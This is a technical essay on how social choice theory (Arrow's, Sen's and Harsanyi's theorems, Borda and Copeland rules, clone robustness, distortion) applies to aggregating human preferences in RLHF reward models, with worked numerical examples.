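The idea is older than RLHF for language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes agreed. In a 2011 LessWrong post, *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog asked what the AI should do if those wishes didn't agree. He listed four criteria for its goals: no dictator, the same decision in the same situation, Pareto, and a version of IIA about adding a new option. He wrote that, by Arrow's theorem, an AI could meet them only if it knew how strongly people preferred one thing to another. He then suggested that neuroscience had found a natural unit for this, the rate at which neurons fire.

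The commenters mostly rejected both the problem and the solution. Wei Dai replied that few people thought Arrow's theorem was the main obstacle. Economists already represent preferences with numbers, but each person's numbers can be rescaled without changing what they describe, and there is no obvious way to put different people's numbers on the same scale. Another commenter imagined someone modifying their own brain to multiply all their utilities by 100. That person's choices would stay the same, but their utilities would have a hundred times as much weight in the total. In the top comment on a follow-up post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a reader also called John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities more relevant than Arrow's.

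Peter Eckersley likewise did not rely on Arrow's theorem in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He wrote that it results from constraints that may not apply to AI systems, such as the inability to compare different people's preferences, and based his own case on impossibility theorems in population ethics, which concerns how to value futures containing different numbers of people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) nevertheless cites him for the claim that impossibility theorems in social choice show that no single objective can satisfy all reasonable demands.

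Some papers from 2026 draw stronger conclusions than Mishra did. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that there is no coherent way to define society's best interest that is also fair and non-dictatorial. The argument works only if "fair" includes IIA, because the Borda count always gives a coherent ranking and counts everyone equally. Arrow's theorem is also about how a rule performs across all possible profiles, so it can't show that the preferences people actually have are impossible to combine.

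In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call universal moral alignment "impossible in principle". They define it as requiring every action the model might take to be acceptable to every group. Alignment in this sense is impossible if no action is acceptable to every group, but that follows from the definition without any theorem about voting. They assume only that some action is acceptable to one group and not to another. This doesn't prove impossibility, because a different action might be acceptable to both.

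They also consider groups that need only a minimum average satisfaction. Suppose each of four groups values its favourite action at 1 and each of the others' favourites at 0.1, and needs an average of at least 0.4. A policy that picks each favourite equally often gives every group 0.325, so it fails all of them. This is a real danger of dividing choices equally among groups, but the example assumes that no compromise action is available. An action worth 0.5 to everyone would satisfy all four groups.

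### Does the theorem apply to training?

Arrow's theorem is about people who rank a fixed list of alternatives. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare that setting with training on feedback:

| | Voting | Training on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | a fixed, finite list | samples from an unlimited range of prompts and responses |
| Input | usually every voter's full ranking | comparisons of a few pairs by each annotator |
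| Result | one or more winners | a reward for any response, including unseen ones |
| Test of success | formal conditions, or how much benefit the choice loses | accuracy on new prompts and responses |

These differences are important, but most of them don't let a developer escape the theorem.

A reward function assigns a number to every response and so ranks them all. Users see only the responses, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model matters only through the policy it leads to. This could be a reason to ask only for a good response instead of a ranking, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that only choose winners.

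A short argument about majorities shows why. Suppose a rule always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose it also satisfies a version of IIA for choices: if x wins and y loses, y can't become a winner unless someone changes how they rank x against y. On Condorcet's profile, two of the three voters prefer c to a. If everyone moves b to the bottom, c beats both others, so c wins and a loses. Nobody has changed how they rank a against c, so a can't win on the original profile. The same reasoning excludes b and c, which leaves no winner. (A language model can also choose among responses at random, which this argument doesn't cover.)

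Arrow's theorem needs only three alternatives that people can rank in every possible way, so a model's ability to generate endless responses doesn't avoid it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the model itself changes as developers collect data.

Arrow's theorem may not apply if people's preferences have enough structure to rule out some rankings. Dai and Fleisig describe each text by a list of numerical features and each voter by a set of weights, so that a voter's reward for a text is the weighted sum of its features. If length is the only feature, everyone prefers either longer or shorter replies, so only two rankings are possible, and majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle. But with two features, three replies with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) get rewards of 0, w₁ and w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the voter's weights. Since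 the weights can be any numbers, all six rankings are possible, and Arrow's theorem applies to these replies.

*The input.* Annotators compare a few pairs instead of ranking every option. If the developer decides in advance who compares which pairs, Arrow's theorem still applies, because each person's answers depend on their full ranking and the procedure therefore turns every profile of rankings into a group preference. Missing data mainly affects which of Arrow's conditions fails. If nobody compares a with b, for example, the procedure may rank b above a even though everyone prefers a, which violates the Pareto condition.

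Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves impossibility theorems for rules that use only a random sample of rankings, each giving one person's ranking of the possible outcomes of one issue. With three or more outcomes per issue, no rule can satisfy probabilistic versions of Pareto and IIA together with a convergence condition. A second theorem covers cases where the results on different issues constrain one another, as a single model's answers to different prompts do. With only two outcomes per issue, majority voting works well if the sample is large enough. So incomplete data does not refute the argument, but Qiu's theorems still assume a form of IIA.

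A reward model has to judge responses that nobody has compared. If IIA applied to the recorded comparisons, data about other responses could not affect the result for a new pair, and the model could learn nothing about that pair. No developer could accept IIA in this form. A developer could still satisfy IIA with respect to people's actual preferences by predicting how each person would compare two new responses and following the majority of the predictions. This procedure could produce cycles even if every prediction were correct.

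### Are Arrow's conditions requirements of democracy?

Arrow's conditions are a poor definition of democratic procedure, though premise 2 treats them as one. Mishra acknowledges in a footnote that "no dictator" is very weak, since a rule that gave all the power to two annotators could satisfy it. Conitzer and colleagues question whether even anonymity carries over from elections to AI, because a developer may have good reason to give more weight to experienced annotators. They also consider treating ethical principles as the voters. A "dictator" would then be a principle that always takes priority over the others, which would not be undemocratic if people had chosen that priority themselves.

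IIA is the weakest part of the premise. The Borda count and instant runoff both violate it, yet few people would call an election undemocratic for using either one. Dai and Fleisig call it "naive" to conclude from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, because which conditions are desirable depends on the decision. They contrast choosing the best explanation of a math problem with choosing how to discuss a conspiracy theory. They note that some political theorists think the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions may call for majority rule.

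Given the theorem, Conitzer and colleagues recommend giving up some of IIA to avoid dictators and small groups with special powers, and choosing carefully among the remaining rules. Standard practice already gives up IIA, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes of fitted Bradley-Terry models. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats the choice of loss function, the formula that training minimizes, as the developer's choice of which conditions to keep.

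Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to make that choice explicit. A group of annotators could rank the same responses, and a stated voting rule could combine their rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. The system could also do this while in use, by generating many candidate replies, simulating a vote on them and returning the winner. The last two designs depend on accurate predictions about people who never gave feedback, and a voting rule can't guarantee that the predictions are accurate.

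### Can the robust theorem repair the argument?

The robust theorem shows that a neutral rule satisfying IIA can avoid almost all cycles on random rankings only if it nearly always copies or reverses one annotator's ranking. For such rules, this result addresses the objection a developer might raise that Arrow's theorem guarantees only one bad profile, which will probably never occur.

Real preferences aren't random, and fewer than 1% of the elections in the earlier count lacked a Condorcet winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but in their theorem the number of responses grows instead.

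A larger difficulty is that the repair covers only rules that satisfy IIA or violate it very rarely. It does not cover the Borda count, which violates IIA often, and someone who accepts that third options can affect a result has no reason to mind if they often do. The robust theorem therefore strengthens premise 3 but not premise 2.

### A version that survives

The argument is sound if its conclusion is about neutrality between methods and not about whether democratic alignment is possible. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, comes close to this version. She concedes that Arrow's formal conditions "do not transfer directly" to RLHF, but holds that no way of combining differing preferences is free of value judgments. The argument can be put like this:

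1. Training one model on conflicting preferences requires some method of combining them.
2. If people can rank three or more responses in any way, every method without a dictator sometimes produces cycles, overrides a unanimous preference or lets third options affect a comparison.
3. Methods that make different choices among these faults can produce different models from the same feedback.
4. People's preferences between responses don't determine which fault is the least bad.
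5. So whoever chooses the method makes a decision about values that the feedback alone can't justify.

This leaves room for democratic alignment. People could debate which method to use and agree on one, as they do when they adopt an electoral system. Arrow's theorem would give them no reason to reject the Borda count if they accepted that its ranking of two options can depend on a third. The same point supports Mishra's most practical proposal, that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. In his example, an auditor who had every annotator's ranking but didn't know the rule could not tell whether the developer should have trained the model to prefer response 1 or response 2.

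## What reward learning computes, and which conditions it breaks

In an idealized setting, fitting a reward model to annotators' comparisons ranks the responses by Borda count. In this setting, annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, there are enough comparisons to show what share of annotators prefers each response in each pair, and the model can give each response any reward independently of the others. Real reward learning falls short on all three, and some of the shortfalls break conditions that the Borda count satisfies.

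### The Borda theorem

Take k responses to one prompt, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. A response compared with itself counts as half a win, so P(y ≻ y) = ½. The win rate of y is its average result against all k responses:

win(y) = (1/k) Σ P(y ≻ z), summed over all z

If n annotators hold complete rankings, the Borda count of y is n(k × win(y) − ½), so win rates and Borda counts put the responses in the same order.

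*Theorem.* In the idealized setting, y has a higher fitted Bradley-Terry reward than y′ exactly when y has the higher Borda count.

To prove this, write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the predicted probability of choosing a response whose reward is higher by t. The fit chooses the rewards that minimize

−Σ P(y ≻ z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs of different responses

At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. That derivative is the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) over all the other responses z. Setting it to zero and adding the half win on both sides gives

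win(y) = (1/k) Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all z

So the fitted model predicts every response's win rate correctly. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all z. This function is the same for every response and increases with t. The equation becomes win(y) = f(r(y)), so a higher reward always goes with a higher win rate, which completes the proof.

A response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid this by adding a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. The penalty adds a small multiple of r(y) to f(r(y)). The sum still increases with r(y), so the order of the responses stays the same.

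The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for win rates to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, but they all assumed people's choices followed the model. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with the Borda count in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

Annotators' choices can conflict even when their values don't. In one part of Anthropic's early dataset, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in another part they chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing information *hidden context*, and they prove that fitting the model also combines choices made in different contexts by Borda count. They suggest estimating a range of scores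 for each response instead of one number. On the Anthropic data, wide ranges showed where the two instructions conflicted. Marking down responses with wide ranges also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

### Which of Arrow's conditions the fit keeps

The idealized fit ranks responses by Borda count, so it meets all of Arrow's conditions except IIA. In the five-voter example, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

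| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model matches each colour's average win rate but gets the share for every pair wrong. Red's average against the other two colours is 70% in both columns, and blue's is 60%. Red's average is right because the model overstates red's support against blue by as much as it understates red's support against green. More data would not help, because the model was already fitted to the exact shares.

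The later training step can enlarge this error. If the original model gave red and blue equally often, and β is 5, the trained model gives red more than four times as often as blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a model should return blue here, because three of the five people rank it first. But nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count generally favours broad acceptability over narrow majority support, as it does here. Critics object that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

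### Near-duplicate responses

A response's win rate depends on which other responses the developer happened to collect, and each near-duplicate counts as a separate rival.

Consider again the three replies about grief, which tie because their majorities form a cycle: religious beats secular, secular beats practical and practical beats religious, each by two to one. Now add a paraphrase of the secular reply, which annotators like exactly as much as the original. The religious reply now beats two rivals instead of one:

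| Reply | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3 |
| Secular | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 3/2 |
| Paraphrase of secular | – | 3/2 |
| Practical | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 |

The religious reply comes first and the practical one last, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit has this weakness even with a penalty on large rewards. They require a method to be *robust to approximate clones*, meaning that adding a response similar enough to an existing one barely changes any existing reward, and the two similar responses get nearly the same reward.

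Their remedy represents each possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. It weights each collected response by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other collected response. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. In the example above, if each of the three distinct replies represents a third of the space, the secular reply and its paraphrase split their third, and the three-way tie returns.

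Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights on a square with sides of length 1. Responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate of the response at (1, 1) is added at (0.9, 1), the weights at the first two corners fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The duplicate gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025, because little of the square is closer to the original than to the duplicate. This uneven split does little harm, since annotators judge the two almost identically.

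They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris by GPT-4o mini. The same model played three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward under the standard fit from romance to art, while the averages under the weighted fit stayed about the same. They built this case to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often near-duplicates distort real reward models.

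The weights also depend on a similarity measure that someone has to choose. The proof assumes that annotators value responses nearly equally if they are close together under this measure. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" could be close under many measures, but annotators would judge them very differently. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, whereas developers often generate new responses for each comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative.

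### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model computes rewards from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, so it can't set each response's reward separately. The shared parameters let it score responses that nobody has judged, but they can also make it violate the Pareto condition.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the reward r(y) of a response y is a weighted sum of its features, and each annotator ranks responses by the same kind of sum with their own weights. Training chooses the reward model's weights to minimize a total loss, which adds ℓ(r(z) − r(y)) each time an annotator prefers y to z. The Bradley-Terry model uses ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^t).

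*Theorem (Ge and colleagues).* Suppose that ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0) and is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. Then there are responses and annotators for which every annotator prefers one response to a second, but the fit gives the second a higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four responses are enough for an example. Suppose two thirds of annotators always prefer the friendlier response, and the other third always prefer the briefer one. The last column gives the best Bradley-Terry fit, with A's reward set to zero.

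| Response | Friendliness | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| A′ | 41 | 81 | −0.04 |
| B | 45 | 60 | 0.36 |
| C | 90 | 5 | 0.83 |

A′ is both friendlier and briefer than A, so every annotator prefers it, yet its reward is lower. The fitted weights are about −0.016 per point of friendliness and −0.022 per point of brevity, so the reward model penalizes both qualities, although every annotator values one of them and none dislikes either.

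This happens because the fit depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their directions. When two thirds of annotators prefer one response, the ideal gap is ln 2, about 0.69. Rewarding friendliness alone can't produce these gaps. B is only 5 points friendlier than A, while C is 45 points friendlier than B, so a weight that put B ahead of A by 0.69 would put C ahead of B by 6.2. The model would then predict almost unanimous support for C over B, although a third of annotators prefer B.

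Penalizing brevity works better because brevity falls more evenly, by 20 points from A to B and 55 from B to C. A small penalty on friendliness evens out the two steps further, to gaps of 0.36 and 0.47. The same weights put A′ slightly behind A, but they differ by only one point on each feature. Correcting that comparison would improve the fit less than it would worsen the fit on the other five.

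If the model could set the four rewards freely, it would rank A′ above A. A more flexible reward model would therefore fix this example, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that others remain. For reward functions that are polynomials of degree d, they construct a failure with d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for d = 1 and 112 for d = 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. In their proofs, they fix the model first and then construct responses on which it fails, so the results don't show that a large model often reverses unanimous preferences in practice.

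With many annotators, full agreement on a pair of responses is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the failure matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. One response could well be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, and a developer would expect the reward model to prefer it.

### Repairing the fit through the data

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the comparisons. When rewards are weighted sums of features, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, which is a vector with a direction and a length. In the example, the vector from A to C is about 90 points long and the one from A to A′ is about 1.4, so comparisons with C have far more influence on the weights.

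The fit provably satisfies Pareto if the arrows point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. The proof also assumes that at least two voters want different things and that the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below, and increasing at zero. The Bradley-Terry loss has these properties.

The proof treats the reward model's weights, and each voter's, as arrows too. When the data is spread perfectly evenly over all directions, a voter's loss for a reward arrow of a given length depends only on the angle between that arrow and the voter's own, and it shrinks as the angle does. Suppose every voter likes some direction x, but the reward model penalizes it. The reward arrow can then turn towards x, without changing length, so that its angle to every voter's arrow gets smaller. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

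A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. This is enough in the example with A and A′, where both weights come out positive, but not in general, because the directions may still be unevenly spread. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths vary.

Covering all directions evenly is much harder. A language model may represent a response with thousands of features, and no finite set of comparisons comes close to covering every direction. Developers could give more weight to rare directions or collect more data there, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data would be enough. The theorem also applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and developers often train the features along with the reward.

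*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits Hollender and Kraiczy with restoring both properties, but they prove that the repaired reward model can still contradict a consistent majority ranking, even on perfectly even data. They doubt that this is a fault. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, a rule that always follows the majority must copy the first group entirely, then switch to the second if two percent of voters change sides. A compromise between the two may be better.

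### Majority labels and single labels

The theorem about the Borda count assumes that the reward model learns what share of annotators prefers each response in a pair. Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's win rate depends only on how many other responses it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this win rate is the *Copeland rule*.

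In the five-voter example, blue beats both other colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue now comes first. More generally, the Copeland rule puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends taking the majority label before fitting the rewards.

When each pair is labeled only with the majority's choice, a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label, so the model can't learn how divided people are. Near-duplicates can still affect which response ranks first. Among the replies about grief, the religious one has the most wins because it beats both secular versions. The Pareto condition can also still fail when responses share parameters. Ge and colleagues prove that if rewards must be weighted sums of features, every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair sometimes reverses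 a unanimous preference.

They offer a different rule that satisfies Pareto and also returns the majority ranking whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. It considers only weights that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses these weights can rank first, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills the remaining places the same way. The rule is a step-by-step procedure for a given list of responses, not a loss that ordinary training could minimize.

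Often only one annotator labels each pair. Xiao and colleagues observe that the recorded shares are then 0 or 1 without any majority vote, so the same argument applies. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest reward. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many conditions in theory.

However, this result concerns the majority of the labels collected for each pair, and when a pair has only one label, that majority is one person's choice. Suppose that in the five-voter example a randomly and independently chosen person labels each pair. Red always beats green, so red wins both its comparisons whenever it beats blue, which happens with probability 40%. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 60% × 60% = 36%, and in the remaining 24% of cases the three labels form a cycle. Red is therefore more likely than blue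 to get the highest reward, even though blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people.

A reward model also scores similar prompts with the same parameters. If it treats a thousand prompts as nearly the same question, their labels average out to roughly the preference shares in the population, and the fit moves back towards the Borda count. The result of Xiao and colleagues therefore applies better to a model that can fit each prompt separately than to one that generalizes across prompts.

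### Which responses the model can tell apart

A reward model's list of alternatives depends partly on its *embedding*, the features it extracts from each response. Two responses with the same features must get the same reward, so they are a single alternative for the model.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, published in June 2026, measures how this affects the fit. It starts from the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve if it knew the exact share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. The reward model's loss above that level is the sum of two parts:

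- The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same.
- The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no set of rewards can reproduce, even after the embedding has merged some responses.

In the paper's example, majority preferences over three responses form a cycle, with two thirds of annotators preferring y₁ to y₂, two thirds y₂ to y₃, and two thirds y₃ to y₁. Suppose the embedding can't distinguish y₁ from y₃. Two thirds prefer y₁ to y₂ but only one third prefer y₃ to y₂, so the merged response ties with y₂. Equal rewards fit this tie perfectly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and all the excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss.

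If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss disappears. But no rewards can reproduce a cycle, so the best fit still gives all three the same reward, and the 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

The paper proves a lower bound on the excess loss, with one term for each part. Adding features to the embedding can't raise the first term. The second term depends on how often three random responses form a cycle with clear majorities, and adding features can't lower its guaranteed minimum. In experiments with jokes, types of sushi and chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The same decomposition holds for direct preference optimization.

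If a larger embedding contains all the features of a smaller one, the lowest achievable total can't rise, because a model can give the same rewards as before without using the new features. In the three-response example, the lowest total stays exactly the same. Where the measured total rose with a larger embedding of this kind, the cause was presumably how the researchers fitted or evaluated the rewards.

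A low agreement cost also doesn't mean that annotators agree. In the example, merging y₁ and y₃ removes the cycle from the model's representation, but two thirds of annotators still prefer y₃ to y₁, and the model can no longer use that preference.

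## Strength of preference and comparisons between people

Suppose 51 annotators slightly prefer one reply and 49 strongly prefer the other. Rankings don't record this difference in strength, so no rule in Arrow's framework can respond to it. Arrow left this information out on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that preferences may differ in strength, but he saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposing preference.

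### Sen's framework

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by giving each person a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every alternative. A rule then turns a list of utility functions into a group ranking. Sen specified what information the numbers carry by stating which changes to them preserve it, and he required the rule to return the same ranking before and after any such change.

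For example, suppose Ann and Bob give numbers to two alternatives, x and y. One rule picks the alternative with the higher total, and another picks the one that is better for whoever is worse off.

| | x | y | Higher total | Better for the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Ann 8, Bob 1 | Ann 4, Bob 4 | x, by 9 to 8 | y, by 4 to 1 |
| Ann's numbers halved | Ann 4, Bob 1 | Ann 2, Bob 4 | y, by 6 to 5 | y, by 2 to 1 |
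| 10 added to Bob's numbers | Ann 8, Bob 11 | Ann 4, Bob 14 | x, by 19 to 18 | x, by 8 to 4 |

Ann and Bob would make the same choices in all three rows, even between gambles. If halving Ann's numbers is only a change of scale, like switching from inches to centimetres, then the total gives different answers to the same question. Adding up utilities makes sense only if people's numbers share a unit, and comparing who is worse off requires comparable utility levels.

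Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds when people express their preferences as numbers, if those numbers can't be compared between people. For numbers, IIA means that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on the numbers people give to x and y. Ann's 8 and 4 become 100 and 99 if we divide them by 4 and add 98, and a similar change can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. If such changes don't affect the group's ranking, only the order of Ann's two numbers can matter, and likewise for everyone else. The rule therefore depends only on people's rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

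A group could rescale everyone's numbers to run from 0 for their worst alternative to 1 for their best, and add them up. This violates IIA, because each person's scale depends on alternatives other than x and y. It may also be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar should count as equally well off when each gets their favourite.

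Arrow's impossibility disappears if the numbers that represent preferences can be compared between people. If everyone's numbers share a unit, ranking alternatives by their sum meets all of Arrow's conditions. If levels are comparable, ranking alternatives by how well off they leave the worst-off person also meets the conditions. This rule is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. Even a shared zero is enough, because the group can prefer whichever alternative leaves fewer people below zero and let one fixed person break ties.

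### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding up utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It uses *lotteries*, which give each alternative some probability. Under expected utility theory, a person's utility for a lottery is the average of their utilities for its outcomes, weighted by probability. Lotteries can then measure strength of preference. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and is indifferent between a strawberry and a lottery with a 30% chance of a banana and a 70% chance of a coconut. If a coconut has utility 0 for her and a banana has utility 1, a strawberry has utility 0.3.

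*Harsanyi's theorem.* Suppose that every person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

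Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. What is it worth to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry? Compare two coin flips:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

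Each person has the same chances either way, so both are indifferent, and so is the group. If we set the group's utility to 0 when both get coconuts, it follows that

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry)

When Bob is certain to get a coconut, only Ann's outcome varies, so the group's utility is Ann's utility times some weight. The same holds for Bob when Ann is certain to get one, and the group's total utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

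This proof gives Ann and Bob separate outcomes, whereas a model's default reply is the same for everyone. The theorem still holds when the outcome is shared, but proving it requires linear algebra, and more than one set of weights may fit.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because Harsanyi's is about a single profile. Arrow's theorem relies on IIA, which connects the results on different profiles, and Harsanyi's premises include no such condition. Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them satisfies Harsanyi's premises on every profile, but it violates IIA because the weights change with people's preferences.

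Sen objected that a theory that adds up utilities should fix the weights before anyone knows the utilities. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) answers this by proving a version of Harsanyi's theorem for many profiles. If IIA holds for the utility numbers, the weights must be the same on every profile, and a requirement to treat people alike then makes the weights equal. But fixed weights require a common unit of utility. If halving Ann's numbers must not change the result, and the same goes for everyone else's, at most one person can have any weight, and that person is a dictator.

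So the theorem shows that the group should add up people's utilities, but not how much weight to give each person. In the example, Ann's weight is the value the group places on giving her a banana and Bob a coconut, and no premise determines that value. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey held that it lets us derive them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither, since the weights only convert each person's scale into the group's.

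Utilities measured by gambles may also differ from well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 units have a total of about 3.2. The group then prefers the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves a robust version of Harsanyi's theorem. If the group violates the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, its utility function differs from a weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that amount. Unlike Kalai's robust theorem, under which rules must be close to a dictatorship, this result doesn't determine the weights.

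### Why comparisons don't reveal total welfare

A reward model outputs numbers, but they don't necessarily measure strength of preference, which Arrow's framework leaves out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one person's answers reveal strength of preference if that person answers the same question many times. But developers usually get one answer from each of many people, and the share who pick one response over another doesn't determine the average difference in how much people value the two.

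In the example below, each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model.

| Population | Share of people | Utility of y minus utility of y′ | Chance of choosing y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 20% | +3.178 | 96% |
| Divided | 80% | −0.575 | 36% |
| Uniform | 100% | −0.080 | 48% |

In the divided population, y wins 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 36% = 48% of comparisons, the same as in the uniform one. The average gap is about +0.18 in the divided population, so y gives more total welfare there, but about −0.08 in the uniform one, where y′ gives more. A reward model fitted to either population gives y′ the higher reward, and we could not tell whether that is a mistake by collecting more answers of this kind.

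This happens because the logistic curve flattens. Raising a gap from 0 to 3 increases the chance of choosing y from 50% to 95%, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than five percentage points. Strong preferences therefore count for less than in proportion to their size. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem arises whenever the probability of a choice isn't a linear function of the utility gap, including when people always choose what they prefer.

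### Distortion

A method that can't find the best response may still find a fairly good one. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated it for several training methods. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the person prefers x to y with probability

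σ(γ(u(x) − u(y)))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and the number γ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. At γ = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time.

No method can avoid distortion if each person makes one comparison. Suppose γ is 5 and there are many responses. Just under 20% of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. These shares make every pair of responses split evenly, so the data contain no clue as to which response is special. Its average utility is about 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08, so a method that can only guess will nearly always get about 2.5 times less than was possible. As the 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches

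D = (γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

If each person makes several comparisons, the same lower bound applies to every method that rarely picks a response that would lose a majority vote against each of the others.

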